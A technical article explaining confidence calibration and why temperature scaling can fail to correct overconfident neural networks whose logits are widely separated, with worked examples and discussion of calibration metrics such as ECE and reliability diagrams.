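# Why temperature scaling can fail to fix overconfidence in deep networks with widely separated logits

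## Confidence, calibration and temperature scaling

A neural network classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed set of classes and gives a probability for its answer. Temperature scaling is a way to correct those probabilities after training. It divides the network's raw scores by a single number, chosen on labelled data that the network did not train on, and changes nothing else. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) calls it the most widely deployed correction of its kind for neural networks. It often works very well. Its failures matter most in networks whose raw scores put one class far ahead of the rest on almost every input, including the inputs they get wrong.

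### From logits to probabilities

A network produces one raw score, called a logit, for each class. A logit can be any real number. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit, then dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

Suppose a network that sorts pictures into cats, dogs and foxes produces the logits 4, 2 and 0. Their exponentials are 54.60, 7.39 and 1.00, which add up to 62.99, so the probabilities are 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. The network's confidence is the probability of its predicted class, here 0.867 for "cat". Dividing the three logits by 2 gives 2, 1 and 0, whose exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00.

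| | Cat | Dog | Fox |
|--|--|--|--|
| Logit | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Probability | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
| Logit divided by 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Probability after division | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |

The prediction is still "cat", but its confidence has dropped from 0.87 to 0.67. At a given temperature, the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, since adding the same constant to all three leaves every probability unchanged. The logit margin is the difference between the largest and second-largest logits. In the example, the margin before scaling is 2, which makes "cat" e² times, or about 7.4 times, as probable as "dog".

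### Calibration and its measures

A classifier is calibrated when its confidence agrees with its accuracy. Of a hundred predictions made at confidence 0.8, eighty should be right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write the condition as

P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1,

where Ŷ is the predicted class, Y the true one and P̂ the confidence. A network whose confidence runs above its accuracy is overconfident, and one whose confidence runs below it is underconfident. Calibration describes groups of predictions. A single prediction is simply right or wrong, and a calibrated network will still make some mistakes at confidence 0.95.

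To continue the example, suppose 100 pictures each receive the logits 4, 2 and 0, and 67 of them are cats, 24 are dogs and 9 are foxes. The network's confidence is 0.87 and its accuracy is 0.67, so it is overconfident by 20 percentage points. Dividing the logits by 2 makes the three probabilities almost exactly match the three frequencies.

The negative log-likelihood (NLL) reflects this improvement. It is the average, over labelled examples, of minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true class. With the original logits, each cat adds 0.14 to the total, each dog 2.14 and each fox 4.14, for an average of 0.98. After the division, each cat adds more (0.41), each dog and fox adds less (1.41 and 2.41), and the average falls to 0.83.

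The Brier score uses squares instead of the logarithms in NLL. For each example, it sums the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the outcome, counting 1 for the true class and 0 for the others, and then averages over examples. In the original example, the score is 0.03 if the true class is cat and 1.53 if it is dog. No example can score more than 2, whereas NLL has no upper limit and penalizes a near-certain mistake far more heavily. Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that a model gets its best expected score by outputting the true probabilities. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) point out in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* that both reward sharp predictions as well as calibrated ones, so a better score need not mean better calibration.

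Expected calibration error (ECE) looks at calibration alone. It sorts n predictions by confidence into M bins of equal width, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of predictions in it:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here |Bₘ| is the number of predictions in bin m, and acc and conf are the accuracy and average confidence in that bin. If 600 of 1,000 predictions fall in a bin with average confidence 0.99 and accuracy 0.95, and the other 400 in a bin with average confidence 0.70 and accuracy 0.60, ECE is 0.6 × 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.064, or 6.4%. A reliability diagram plots each bin's accuracy on the vertical axis against its average confidence on the horizontal axis. Perfectly calibrated bins lie on the diagonal, and overconfident bins lie below it. The diagram does not show how many predictions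 each bin holds. ECE depends on the choice of bins, which matters a great deal when nearly all predictions fall in the top bin.

### Temperature scaling and where it came from

In full, temperature scaling replaces the softmax probability of class k with

pₖ = exp(zₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where the z's are the logits and T, the temperature, is a positive number shared by all classes and all inputs. The name comes from statistical physics, where the same formula describes how a system spreads itself over states of different energy, more evenly as it gets hotter. A temperature above 1 pulls the probabilities towards equality, and a temperature below 1 pushes them apart. Since division by a positive number keeps the logits in order, the predicted class never changes, and neither does accuracy.

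Temperature scaling keeps the trained network's weights fixed and picks the T that gives the lowest NLL on a calibration set, a batch of labelled examples held out from training. For the hundred pictures above, that T would be very close to 2. The fitted T can also be below 1. *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* (2026) reports slightly underconfident brain-scan classifiers, for which an average temperature of 0.62 cut ECE from about 7% to about 2%.

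The idea behind temperature scaling is much older than deep learning. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) traces it to the statistician David Cox, who used it in 1958 to test the calibration of two-class predictions. Cox's test multiplies the log-odds of each prediction by a slope, equivalent to 1/T, and checks whether the best-fitting slope is 1. A slope between 0 and 1 means, in Cox's words, that the "probabilities vary too much", which is now called overconfidence. Adding an intercept turns the test into a correction called logistic recalibration. *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* (Mishra, McClelland and colleagues, 2021) describes this as the most prominent method for recalibrating a risk score.

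John Platt arrived at nearly the same formula around 1999 while working on support vector machines. These classifiers produce a score f with no probabilistic meaning, which Platt converted to a probability with the curve 1 / (1 + exp(Af + B)). *A Note on Platt’s Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines*, by Lin, Lin and Weng, describes how A and B are fitted by maximum likelihood, using targets slightly above 0 for negatives and slightly below 1 for positives. With N positive examples, the target for each positive is (N + 1)/(N + 2).

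Guo and colleagues adapted Platt scaling by dropping the intercept and multiplying all the logits of a many-class network by the one remaining parameter. They knew of no earlier use of a temperature for calibration, though Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues had popularised it in 2015 for distillation, which trains a small network to imitate a large one. The problem they had found was new. LeNet, a small network designed in the 1990s, had an average confidence close to its accuracy on CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small photographs in 100 classes. A 110-layer residual network (ResNet) was more accurate on the same photographs but badly overconfident. A selection of their results shows the effect of temperature scaling on this overconfidence.

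| Data | Network | Test error | ECE before | ECE after |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| CIFAR-100 (photographs, 100 classes) | ResNet, 110 layers | 27.83% | 16.53% | 1.26% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs, 10 classes) | ResNet, 110 layers | 6.21% | 4.60% | 0.83% |
| ImageNet (photographs, 1,000 classes) | ResNet, 152 layers | 22.31% | 5.48% | 1.86% |
| 20 News (articles, 20 classes) | Deep averaging network | 20.06% | 8.02% | 4.11% |
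| Reuters (articles, 8 classes) | Deep averaging network | 2.97% | 0.85% | 0.91% |

Temperature scaling helped most clearly on the CIFAR-100 network, which was strongly overconfident. A single temperature removed more than 90% of its calibration error and lowered its negative log-likelihood from 1.50 to 1.04. Calibration error on Reuters rose slightly, but it was already close to zero.

More elaborate corrections helped little. Vector scaling, which gives each class its own multiplier and offset, reached a calibration error of 1.32% on the CIFAR-100 network, and the multipliers it learned were nearly all equal. Matrix scaling, which also mixes the logits of different classes, overfitted the calibration set and ended at 25.49%, worse than no correction. Guo and colleagues concluded that miscalibration is "intrinsically low dimensional". Their experiments reasonably support this conclusion,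 but the calibration and test examples came from the same distribution, and the main measure of calibration was an average over all predictions. The conclusion is less reliable when either condition changes.

Temperature scaling became the default because it leaves accuracy unchanged and fitting it is a convex problem in one variable that takes a fraction of a second. The widely used Python library scikit-learn added it as a built-in option in *Version 1.8* (2025). Gillis and Trappenberg use temperature scaling as their standard example of post-hoc calibration. They rate post-hoc calibration as a strong baseline that takes almost no extra work on data like the calibration set, but warn that it degrades when the data shift.

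### Two meanings of "separable"

Researchers use "separation" to describe two different properties of a classifier, and much of the confusion about temperature scaling comes from conflating them.

A network has widely separated logits when its margin, the gap between its largest and second-largest logits, is large on almost every input, whether or not the prediction is right. Chidambaram and Ge (2023), in *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps*, measured margins on training images using a ResNeXt-50, a deep image network. On CIFAR-10 the largest logit averaged 14.6 and the second largest 0.4. That margin of 14.2 gives the leading class odds of about 1.5 million to one over the runner-up. The average margin was 13.2 on CIFAR-100 and 15.7 on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. Such odds do little harm on training images, because the network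 gets nearly all of them right, but they are harmful when new images receive similar margins and some of the predictions are wrong.

The other property is error discrimination, or how well confidence separates right predictions from wrong ones. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) use the term "confidence separability" for this in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the probability that a random correct answer has higher confidence than a random incorrect one (*How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, 2026). A value of 1 means that every correct answer has higher confidence than every incorrect one, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

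Error discrimination is also distinct from calibration. Suppose a model makes two predictions, one right and one wrong. If both have confidence 0.5, calibration is perfect but AUROC is 0.5. If the right one has confidence 0.99 and the wrong one 0.98, AUROC is 1 but the pair is grossly overconfident. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) uses a similar example to argue that studies should report both quantities.

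Some training methods make networks less overconfident on average but also make their confidence a poorer guide to which answers are wrong. Zhu and colleagues measured AUROC on CIFAR-10 for training methods that earlier work had credited with better calibration. An ordinary 110-layer ResNet scored 90.8%. The score was 86.9% with mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels, and 81.9% with label smoothing, which trains on targets slightly short of certainty.

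When a model's confidence discriminates poorly between correct and wrong answers, withholding low-confidence answers to reduce errors also discards many correct ones, and calibration does not reduce this loss. For language models answering factual questions, *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) finds published AUROC values mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. In a simulation with an AUROC of 0.71, withholding the least confident answers until the error rate fell from 25% to 5% discarded 52% of the correct ones.

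Widely separated logits are harmless in a network that is nearly always right. In an audit of commercial and open classifiers, *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) found that 724 of 728 Portuguese answers returned at confidence 1.00 were correct. Such logits become a problem when the network also has poor error discrimination, so that it assigns as much confidence to its wrong answers as to its correct ones.

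In an extreme case, a ten-class network might give every input a top logit exactly 14 above the other nine, which are tied, and be right 90% of the time. Its confidence would always be above 0.99999. A temperature of about 3.2 would lower every confidence to 0.90 and bring ECE on similar data to zero. But wrong answers would still have the same confidence as right ones, and on a harder batch of inputs, with 70% accuracy and the same margins, the network would again be overconfident by 20 percentage points.

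Real networks are less uniform, but some show part of the pattern. *SECURE-AI* (2026) describes a detector of coughs in audio recordings that needed a temperature of 8.57, which shrank the gap between confidence and accuracy about tenfold. The F1 score, which combines the share of coughs found with the share of alarms that were real, rose by only 1.9 points, even though a new decision threshold was chosen along with the temperature. On the test set, 1,269 of the detector's 3,168 alarms were false.

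Large margins alone therefore do not determine whether temperature scaling will work. The CIFAR-100 result shows that strong overconfidence does not determine it either. For a network with widely separated logits, the question is what else must be true of its errors, the calibration set and the data it receives in use for a single fitted temperature to leave it overconfident.

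## What dividing all logits by one number can and cannot change

Dividing all logits by T shrinks or stretches every margin by the same factor. Whether a single T can calibrate a network depends on how the network's accuracy varies with the margin. For two classes, the exact condition can be derived with algebra.

### The straight-line condition

Suppose a two-class network gives an input a margin m, so that one logit exceeds the other by m. After scaling, its confidence is

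c = exp(m/T) / (exp(m/T) + 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−m/T)),

which is the sigmoid function of m/T. Solving for m/T gives log(c / (1 − c)) = m/T. The left-hand side is the log-odds of the confidence.

Now let a(m) be the network's accuracy on inputs with margin m. Each margin produces exactly one confidence, so perfect calibration requires confidence to equal accuracy at every margin that occurs:

log(a(m) / (1 − a(m))) = m/T

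A temperature T calibrates a network perfectly only if the log-odds of being right, plotted against the margin, fall on a straight line through the origin with slope 1/T. The size of the margins does not matter. A network with margins of 30 and 60 may be severely overconfident, but T = 20 will calibrate it perfectly if it is right 82% of the time at margin 30 and 95% of the time at margin 60. If the points follow any other shape, no temperature will calibrate the network perfectly, even if it is only mildly overconfident.

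Suppose half of all inputs have margin m = 4 and half have m = 12, and we choose the temperature T that minimises the negative log-likelihood. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the average of m × (confidence − accuracy) is zero at this T. A gap between confidence and accuracy therefore counts three times as much in the fit for an input at margin 12 as for one at margin 4.

| Shape of the log-odds | Accuracy at margins 4 and 12 | Fitted T | Confidence at margins 4 and 12 |
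|--|--|--|--|
| Line through the origin | 73%, 95% | 4.00 | 73%, 95% |
| Plateau | 90%, 90% | 3.93 | 73%, 96% |
| Line with an offset of −1 | 50%, 88% | 7.35 | 63%, 84% |
| Falling curve | 95%, 80% | 5.65 | 67%, 89% |

On the plateau, a larger margin no longer means a better chance of being right, but the scaled confidence still rises with it. The network is therefore underconfident at margin 4 and overconfident at margin 12. The fitted temperature is almost the same as for the perfect line, so its value does not reveal the misfit. The offset has the opposite effect and leaves the network overconfident at the small margin. The intercept in Cox's logistic recalibration would not remove this overconfidence, because it shifts every input towards the same class instead of lowering confidence in both. Temperature scaling fits the falling curve worst, because no positive T can give less confidence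 to a larger margin.

Temperature scaling is restrictive when logits are widely separated because it preserves the ratios between margins. If all margins lie between 12 and 16, the log-odds at the top of that range will always be four-thirds of the log-odds at the bottom. A temperature that gives 70% confidence at margin 12 therefore gives only 76% at margin 16. This does no harm if accuracy is nearly constant across the range. But if accuracy climbs from 70% to 99%, no temperature can closely match that rise.

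With more than two classes, the confidence depends on the lower-ranked logits as well as the margin m. If all K − 1 losing classes have the same logit, the log-odds of the confidence equal m/T − log(K − 1), which is still a straight line in m but no longer passes through the origin.

### Inputs with equal margins

The ten-class example earlier gave every input the same margin. If a two-class network does the same, the graph of log-odds has only one point, and a line through the origin can pass through it whenever accuracy is above 50%. With a margin of 10 and an accuracy of 90%, the log-odds are 2.197, so the temperature is 10 / 2.197 = 4.55. Dividing the logits by 4.55 lowers every confidence from 0.99995 to 0.90 and calibration error from 10% to zero, but as before, errors keep the same confidence as correct answers.

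An average can also hide differences in difficulty between groups of inputs. Suppose all margins are still 10, but the network is right on 99% of an easy group containing 80% of inputs and on 60% of a hard group containing the rest. Overall accuracy is 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.912, which gives T = 4.28. Calibration error is again zero, and the reliability diagram shows a single point on the diagonal. But the network is overconfident by 31 percentage points on the hard group, where about 91% of the errors occur, and underconfident by 8 points on the easy group.

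Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, give a formula for what scaling leaves behind in such cases. They split the expected loss of a probabilistic classifier into three parts:

expected loss = miscalibration + grouping loss + irreducible uncertainty

Miscalibration is the mismatch between the score and the actual frequencies among inputs with that score. Grouping loss arises when inputs with different chances of belonging to a class receive the same score. The last part is the uncertainty that remains even when one knows everything about the input. Applied to the Brier score in the example, and supposing that an input reveals its group and nothing more about whether the prediction is right, the formula gives these values:

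| | Miscalibration | Grouping loss | Irreducible uncertainty | Brier score |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| Before scaling | 0.015 | 0.049 | 0.112 | 0.176 |
| After scaling | 0 | 0.049 | 0.112 | 0.161 |

Scaling removes all the miscalibration but doesn't change the grouping loss, which was three times as large. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado show that this limit applies to every correction that takes only the score as its input, however flexible its shape. A more flexible curve could repair the failures in the earlier table, but reducing the grouping loss requires more information about each input. With many classes, some of that information may lie in the lower-ranked logits. *Post-Calibration Reliability Reranking of Relevance Decisions via Label-wise Monotone Projection* (2026) separates calibration from the remaining problem of ordering predictions that have the same calibrated confidence but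 different risks of being wrong.

### What scaling does to one input's probabilities

Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. It is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely. Mattei and Loureiro relate it to the temperature through a short formula. Writing β for 1/T and H for the entropy of the scaled probabilities, they show that

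dH/dβ = −β × Var(z),

where Var(z) is the variance of the logits when one draws the class at random from the scaled probabilities. A variance is never negative, so entropy can only rise as T rises. Dabah and Tirer (2024), in *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers*, had already proved that raising T above 1 increases entropy.

Mattei and Loureiro also point to a stronger result, which Marshall and Olkin published in 1965. For any k, raising T never increases the combined probability of the k most likely classes. With k = 1, this means that raising T never increases the model's confidence on any input. A single temperature therefore cannot lower confidence on the hard group above while raising it on the easy group.

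This holds for each input separately. When averaged over many inputs, the class probabilities can become less even although each prediction becomes less certain. Suppose a two-class network labels half its inputs "cat" with confidence 0.999 and the other half "dog" with confidence 0.98. The average probability of "cat" is 0.51. At T = 4, the two confidences fall to 0.85 and 0.73, and the average probability of "cat" rises to 0.56.

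Spreading probability over more classes also affects methods that use the whole distribution. Conformal prediction outputs a set of classes that should contain the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. One variant, adaptive prediction sets, adds up the probabilities from the most likely class downwards. Dabah and Tirer applied it to a 50-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 with a fitted temperature of 1.52. After scaling, the sets still contained the true class about 90% of the time, but their average size grew from 5.3 classes to 9.1. Scaling improved calibration and made coverage more even across classes, but the larger sets were less useful.

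Mattei and Loureiro show that, among all distributions over the classes with a given entropy, the one closest to a network's original output for an input is a temperature-scaled version of that output. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ q log(q/p), from the original distribution p to the new one q. The result requires a unique top class and no zero probabilities. In their example, a network outputs 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, with an entropy of 0.36. Raising the entropy to 0.9 requires a temperature of about 2.7, which gives roughly 0.62, 0.26 and 0.12.

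Scaling thus changes the output as little as possible for the uncertainty it adds, which is a good reason to use it when the network's output has the right shape but is too sharp. However, the theorem concerns closeness to the network's output, not to the true probabilities, and it takes the target entropy as given. The right entropy may vary from input to input, but calibration fits one T for all inputs.

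A general linear correction, such as matrix scaling, replaces the vector of logits z with Wz + b, where W is a matrix and b a vector. Mattei and Loureiro also prove that the only choices of W and b that leave the top class unchanged for every possible z are equivalent to temperature scaling. This explains why temperature scaling has so few direct competitors.

The proof uses logits with ties. If all logits are zero, every class ties for first place, so all entries of b must be equal. Setting a few logits to 1 and the rest to 0 then shows that the off-diagonal entries within each column of W must be equal, and that each diagonal entry must exceed the others in its column by the same positive amount β. The rest of W and b adds the same number to every logit, which doesn't change the softmax output, so the transformation is equivalent to multiplying the logits by β, or dividing them by T = 1/β.

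A correction that can fit a plateau and is guaranteed to keep every prediction must therefore be nonlinear in the logits, for instance by letting the temperature depend on the margin. The theorem covers all possible logits, so a particular matrix could still leave every prediction on a given test set unchanged. Mattei and Loureiro see their result as an argument both for temperature scaling, which is as flexible as a linear correction can be if it must keep every prediction, and for nonlinear methods.

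### Ranking inputs by confidence

With two classes, confidence rises with the gap between the two logits at every temperature, so scaling cannot change how inputs rank by confidence. AUROC depends only on this ranking, so it does not change either. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026), a paper on getting reasoning models to withhold doubtful answers, notes that the ranking stays the same for questions with two options.

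With three or more classes, the ranking can change. If gⱼ is the gap between the top logit and the logit of class j, the confidence is

c = 1 / (1 + Σⱼ exp(−gⱼ/T)),

where the sum runs over the losing classes. Consider two inputs to a three-class network. Input A has one close rival and one distant one, while input B has two rivals at the same moderate distance.

| | Gaps to the top logit | Confidence at T = 0.5 | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 2 |
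|--|--|--|--|--|
| Input A | 2 and 20 | 0.982 | 0.881 | 0.731 |
| Input B | 2.5 and 2.5 | 0.987 | 0.859 | 0.636 |

The order switches at T = 0.72. At low temperatures, confidence depends almost entirely on the margin, the gap between the top two logits, and B ranks higher because its margin is larger. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (Cattelan and Silva, 2023) shows that ranking by confidence at a small T approximates ranking by margin, which is the same at every temperature. At high temperatures, the gaps between the top logit and all the others matter, and the ranking approaches a ranking by the sum of those gaps.

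Raising the temperature can also reverse which of two inputs is more confident. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, give an example in which the gaps between the top logit and the other two are (1, 1) for one input and (0.1, 3) for the other. The first input is more confident at T = 1 (0.576 against 0.512) but less confident at T = 3 (0.411 against 0.428). They argue that such swaps are rare because the two confidence curves cross only at isolated temperatures, but this does not quite follow. A pair of inputs changes order whenever its crossing point lies between 1 and the fitted T, which could be true of many pairs.

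How much temperature scaling changes the ranking of predictions by confidence varies greatly between networks. In *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) compared 523 ImageNet classifiers and found that temperature scaling improved AUROC for most of them. Cattelan and Silva studied 84 ImageNet classifiers using a score that is 0 when confidence ranks the predictions perfectly and 1 when the ranking is random. EfficientNet-V2-XL, an accurate network known for being poor at distinguishing its correct predictions from its errors, improved from 0.44 without scaling to 0.35 with a temperature fitted in the usual way, and to 0.20 with a temperature chosen to optimise the ranking. VGG16, an older network, stayed at about 0.18 in all three cases.

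These gains occurred mostly in networks that were not overconfident. *Which models are innately best at uncertainty estimation?* (2022), an earlier version of the 523-network study, reports that the models whose AUROC improved tended to have fitted temperatures below 1. Cattelan and Silva likewise found that highly confident networks tended to rank their predictions well already, and that the networks with most to gain were underconfident. On CIFAR-100, Rabanser and Papernot tested a small convolutional network, a ResNet-18 and a WideResNet-50. Temperature scaling reduced calibration error in all three but barely changed how well confidence separated correct predictions from errors. Averaging five separately trained networks improved the ranking more than any other method they tried. Scaling can therefore improve error discrimination, but it is unlikely to do so much for an overconfident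 network that needs a temperature above 1. Since the effect is hard to predict, *A Controlled Audit of Architectural Complexity in Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Organ Ultrasound Classification* (2026) reports deferral performance before and after scaling.

### Deferring doubtful cases to people

Many systems accept a network's confident predictions and send the rest to a person. If a system sends the least confident 10% of cases, only the ranking by confidence matters, and with two classes temperature scaling doesn't change that ranking. If it sends every case below a fixed confidence, such as 0.90, scaling changes how many cases it sends. With two classes, though, a different cut-off on the unscaled confidence would select the same cases.

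Calibration helps people choose a sensible cut-off for review. If a review costs 1 unit and an error costs 10, a case is worth reviewing when its chance of error exceeds 10%, which means a calibrated confidence below 0.90. But this rule can work poorly when the confidence doesn't distinguish hard inputs from easy ones. In the example with easy and hard groups, every input has a scaled confidence of 0.912, so the system accepts them all. It makes 88 errors in 1,000 inputs, at a cost of 880. Sending the 200 hard inputs to a reviewer who is always right would reduce the total cost to 280, with 200 for the reviews and 80 for the 8 remaining errors.

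Galil and colleagues give a more extreme comparison between two models that predict the direction of share prices. One is right 95% of the time and always has confidence 0.95. The other is right only 40% of the time, but has confidence 0.6 when it is right and 0.4 when it is wrong. The first is perfectly calibrated, while the second has a calibration error of 40%. Yet an investor can avoid all losses with the second model by ignoring every prediction made at 0.4, whereas each prediction from the first has a 5% chance of being wrong.

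*Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (Maganti, 2026) tested deferral on retinal photographs with a network that labels each pixel as blood vessel or background. It compared two measures of uncertainty. Monte Carlo dropout runs the network 30 times with random parts switched off, and test-time augmentation runs it on six flipped or rotated copies of the image. Both treat a pixel as doubtful when the runs disagree.

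| | Fitted T | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before and after | Cut in error rate when deferring 25% of pixels |
|--|--|--|--|--|--|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 1.20 | 3.5% | 4.3% | 0.722 | 42% |
| Test-time augmentation | 1.35 | 3.5% | 3.9% | 0.881 | 80% |

Temperature scaling made calibration slightly worse and did not improve deferral. Calibration error was already low, so this is weak evidence about strongly overconfident networks. AUROC stayed constant, as expected, because the ranking came from disagreement between runs, not from the scaled probabilities. The difference between the two rows is more informative: with the same share of pixels sent for review, a better uncertainty signal nearly doubled the reduction in errors. Maganti also describes mistakes that neither signal would catch, in which the network confidently labels thin vessels as background. These pixels have low uncertainty,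 and recalibration does not raise their priority for review.

Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, reports a result close to the equal-margin case. Ferdous asked Qwen2-VL-2B, a small model that answers questions about images in text, to identify dishes in 100 photographs by choosing from four options, and to state its confidence as a number. The photographs appeared in their original form and in 18 degraded versions. Average stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 in all 19 conditions, even in severe low light, where accuracy fell to 22%.

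Ferdous then fitted a temperature to these stated confidences, not to the model's logits, using clean images. The model was right on 99% of those, so the fitted temperature was 0.50, which raises confidence. Calibration error on clean images fell from 9.0% to 0.2%, but in severe low light it rose from 65.0% to 75.6%. A temperature of 0.50 doubles the log-odds, so a stated confidence of 0.87 becomes about 0.98, even further above an accuracy of 22%. A higher temperature would have reduced that gap, but it could not have made nearly constant confidences useful for choosing which answers to check.

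Under strong glare, where the same model got 13% of answers wrong, the average probability of the words in its answer separated right answers from wrong ones better than its stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.91 compared with 0.69. In severe low light, however, the AUROC for average word probability was only 0.62, which is too close to chance to distinguish reliably with a sample of about 100 answers.

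## Reading calibration measurements when nearly every prediction is near certainty

A confidence histogram shows how many predictions fall in each confidence bin, which a reliability diagram leaves out. For a network with widely separated logits, the histogram typically has one tall bar at the right-hand edge and very little elsewhere. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) fitted smooth curves to the confidences of ten image classifiers. The concentration near 1 was strongest on CIFAR-10, where the networks were most accurate, and weakest on ImageNet. One of their curves, a beta distribution with parameters 2.8 and 0.05, puts about 93% of predictions in the top bin of fifteen (0.933 to 1).

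### Diagrams with one crowded bin

Suppose a two-class model makes 10,000 test predictions, and 9,700 of them fall in the top bin of a 15-bin reliability diagram. The other 300 spread over the seven bins below it, about 43 in each, so most of the visible curve represents only 3% of the predictions. The seven lowest bins are empty because confidence cannot fall below 0.5. If the true accuracy in one of the sparse bins is 70%, the measured accuracy has a standard error of 7 percentage points, so a 10-point gap from the diagonal may be chance. The top bin has a standard error of only 0.2 points, but on the plot it is a narrow strip in which a confidence of 0.99 and an accuracy of 0.97 look almost the same.

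Maximum calibration error (MCE), the largest gap in any bin, is affected most when nearly every prediction is near certainty, because the other bins hold few predictions. For a 152-layer ResNet with 1.98% error on SVHN, Guo and colleagues report that temperature scaling cut ECE from 0.44% to 0.17% but MCE only from 19.4% to 18.1%. If total ECE is 0.17%, a bin with an 18-point gap can hold at most 0.9% of the 26,032 test images, so the worst bin contains 245 images or fewer. On a five-class film-review sentiment task with 2,210 test sentences, ECE fell from 6.7% to 2.6% while MCE rose from 27.9% to 44.8%. Guo and colleagues warn that MCE depends heavily on the choice of bins and is poorly suited to small test sets.

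A better plot draws two histograms under the curve, one for correct predictions and one for errors, as *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) does for language models. If both cluster near 1, the model's confidence is as high on its errors as on its correct answers, even if the curve lies close to the diagonal. Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, describe omitting any such plot as a common pitfall. In one of their comparisons, a reliability diagram made a correction method look poor around confidence 0.2, where the method made almost no predictions.

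### When calibration error equals the error rate

If a model is overconfident in every bin, its ECE is its average confidence minus its accuracy. A model with confidence 1 on every input therefore has an ECE equal to its error rate. At 99% accuracy, its ECE is 1%, which is lower than the 1.26% that temperature scaling achieved on CIFAR-100, even though the model assigns confidence 1 to all its wrong predictions.

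Dividing ECE by the error rate is more informative. Write ε for the error rate. Average confidence is then 1 − ε + ECE, which falls short of 1 by ε − ECE. The errors can account for at most the whole of that shortfall:

ε × (1 − average confidence on errors) ≤ ε − ECE

So average confidence on errors is at least ECE/ε. The table applies this bound, assuming overconfidence in every bin, to image classifiers from Guo and colleagues and language models from Wang's *The Verification Tax* (2026). MMLU and ARC-Challenge are sets of multiple-choice exam questions.

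| Model and data | Error rate | ECE | Lowest possible average confidence on errors |
|--|--|--|--|
| ResNet-152, SVHN | 2.0% | 0.4% | 0.22 |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 6.2% | 4.6% | 0.74 |
| Llama-3.1-405B, MMLU | 16.0% | 11.8% | 0.74 |
| Llama-4-Maverick, MMLU | 27.3% | 26.2% | 0.96 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B, ARC-Challenge | 3.9% | 3.8% | 0.98 |

Qwen3-Next has a low ECE on ARC-Challenge only because it makes few errors, and its average confidence on those errors is about 0.98 or more. ECE alone therefore makes it look three times as well calibrated as Llama-3.1 on MMLU.

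### Flaws of expected calibration error

Underconfidence and overconfidence can cancel within a bin. Suppose a model makes 1,000 predictions, half with confidence 0.92 and accuracy 0.95, and half with confidence 0.99 and accuracy 0.96. Ten bins of equal width put them all in the top bin, where average confidence and average accuracy are both 0.955, so ECE is zero. Two equal-mass bins, which hold equal numbers of predictions, would separate the halves and give an ECE of 0.03. Temperature scaling leaves this mix of underconfidence and overconfidence when accuracy levels off at large margins.

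Equal-mass bins also have a weakness, because they can group widely different confidences together. If 9,500 of 10,000 predictions have confidence above 0.99, the lowest of ten bins contains the other 500 predictions, which can fall anywhere below 0.99, and 500 from above it. No choice of bins can separate easy inputs from hard ones that share the same confidence, as in the earlier equal-margin example.

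The choice of bins can change practical conclusions. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) asked language models to state their confidence from 0 to 100, and their answers clustered on a few values. Equal-width and equal-mass ECE differed by up to 3.7 percentage points on the same answers. Roelofs and colleagues used ECE to choose between temperature scaling and two more flexible corrections for ten image classifiers. With the usual fifteen equal-width bins, ECE selected the best method, as judged by smooth curves fitted to the data, for only three of the ten. Their variant, ECE-sweep, which uses as many equal-mass bins as it can while accuracy still rises from bin to bin, selected the best method for seven.

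Tiny changes in confidence can also cause large jumps in ECE. Suppose all 1,000 predictions have confidence 0.900 and 900 are right, so ECE is zero. Raising the confidence of the 100 errors to 0.901 moves them across a bin edge. One bin then holds the 900 correct predictions and the other holds the 100 errors, so ECE jumps to 0.18. Finer bins don't solve this. *Uniform convergence of the smooth calibration error* (2025) cites a proof that a model can be arbitrarily close to perfect calibration and still have an unbinned ECE of almost one half.

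In small samples, ECE is biased upwards for well-calibrated models, because it averages the absolute gaps between confidence and accuracy, so random gaps add up instead of cancelling. For example, suppose two models are each 99% accurate and are tested on 100 examples. One always has confidence 0.99, so it is perfectly calibrated, and the other always has confidence 1. On average, the calibrated model has an ECE of 0.7% and the certain one 1.0%. But each model has a 37% chance of making no errors, in which case the calibrated model's ECE is 1% and the certain model's is 0.

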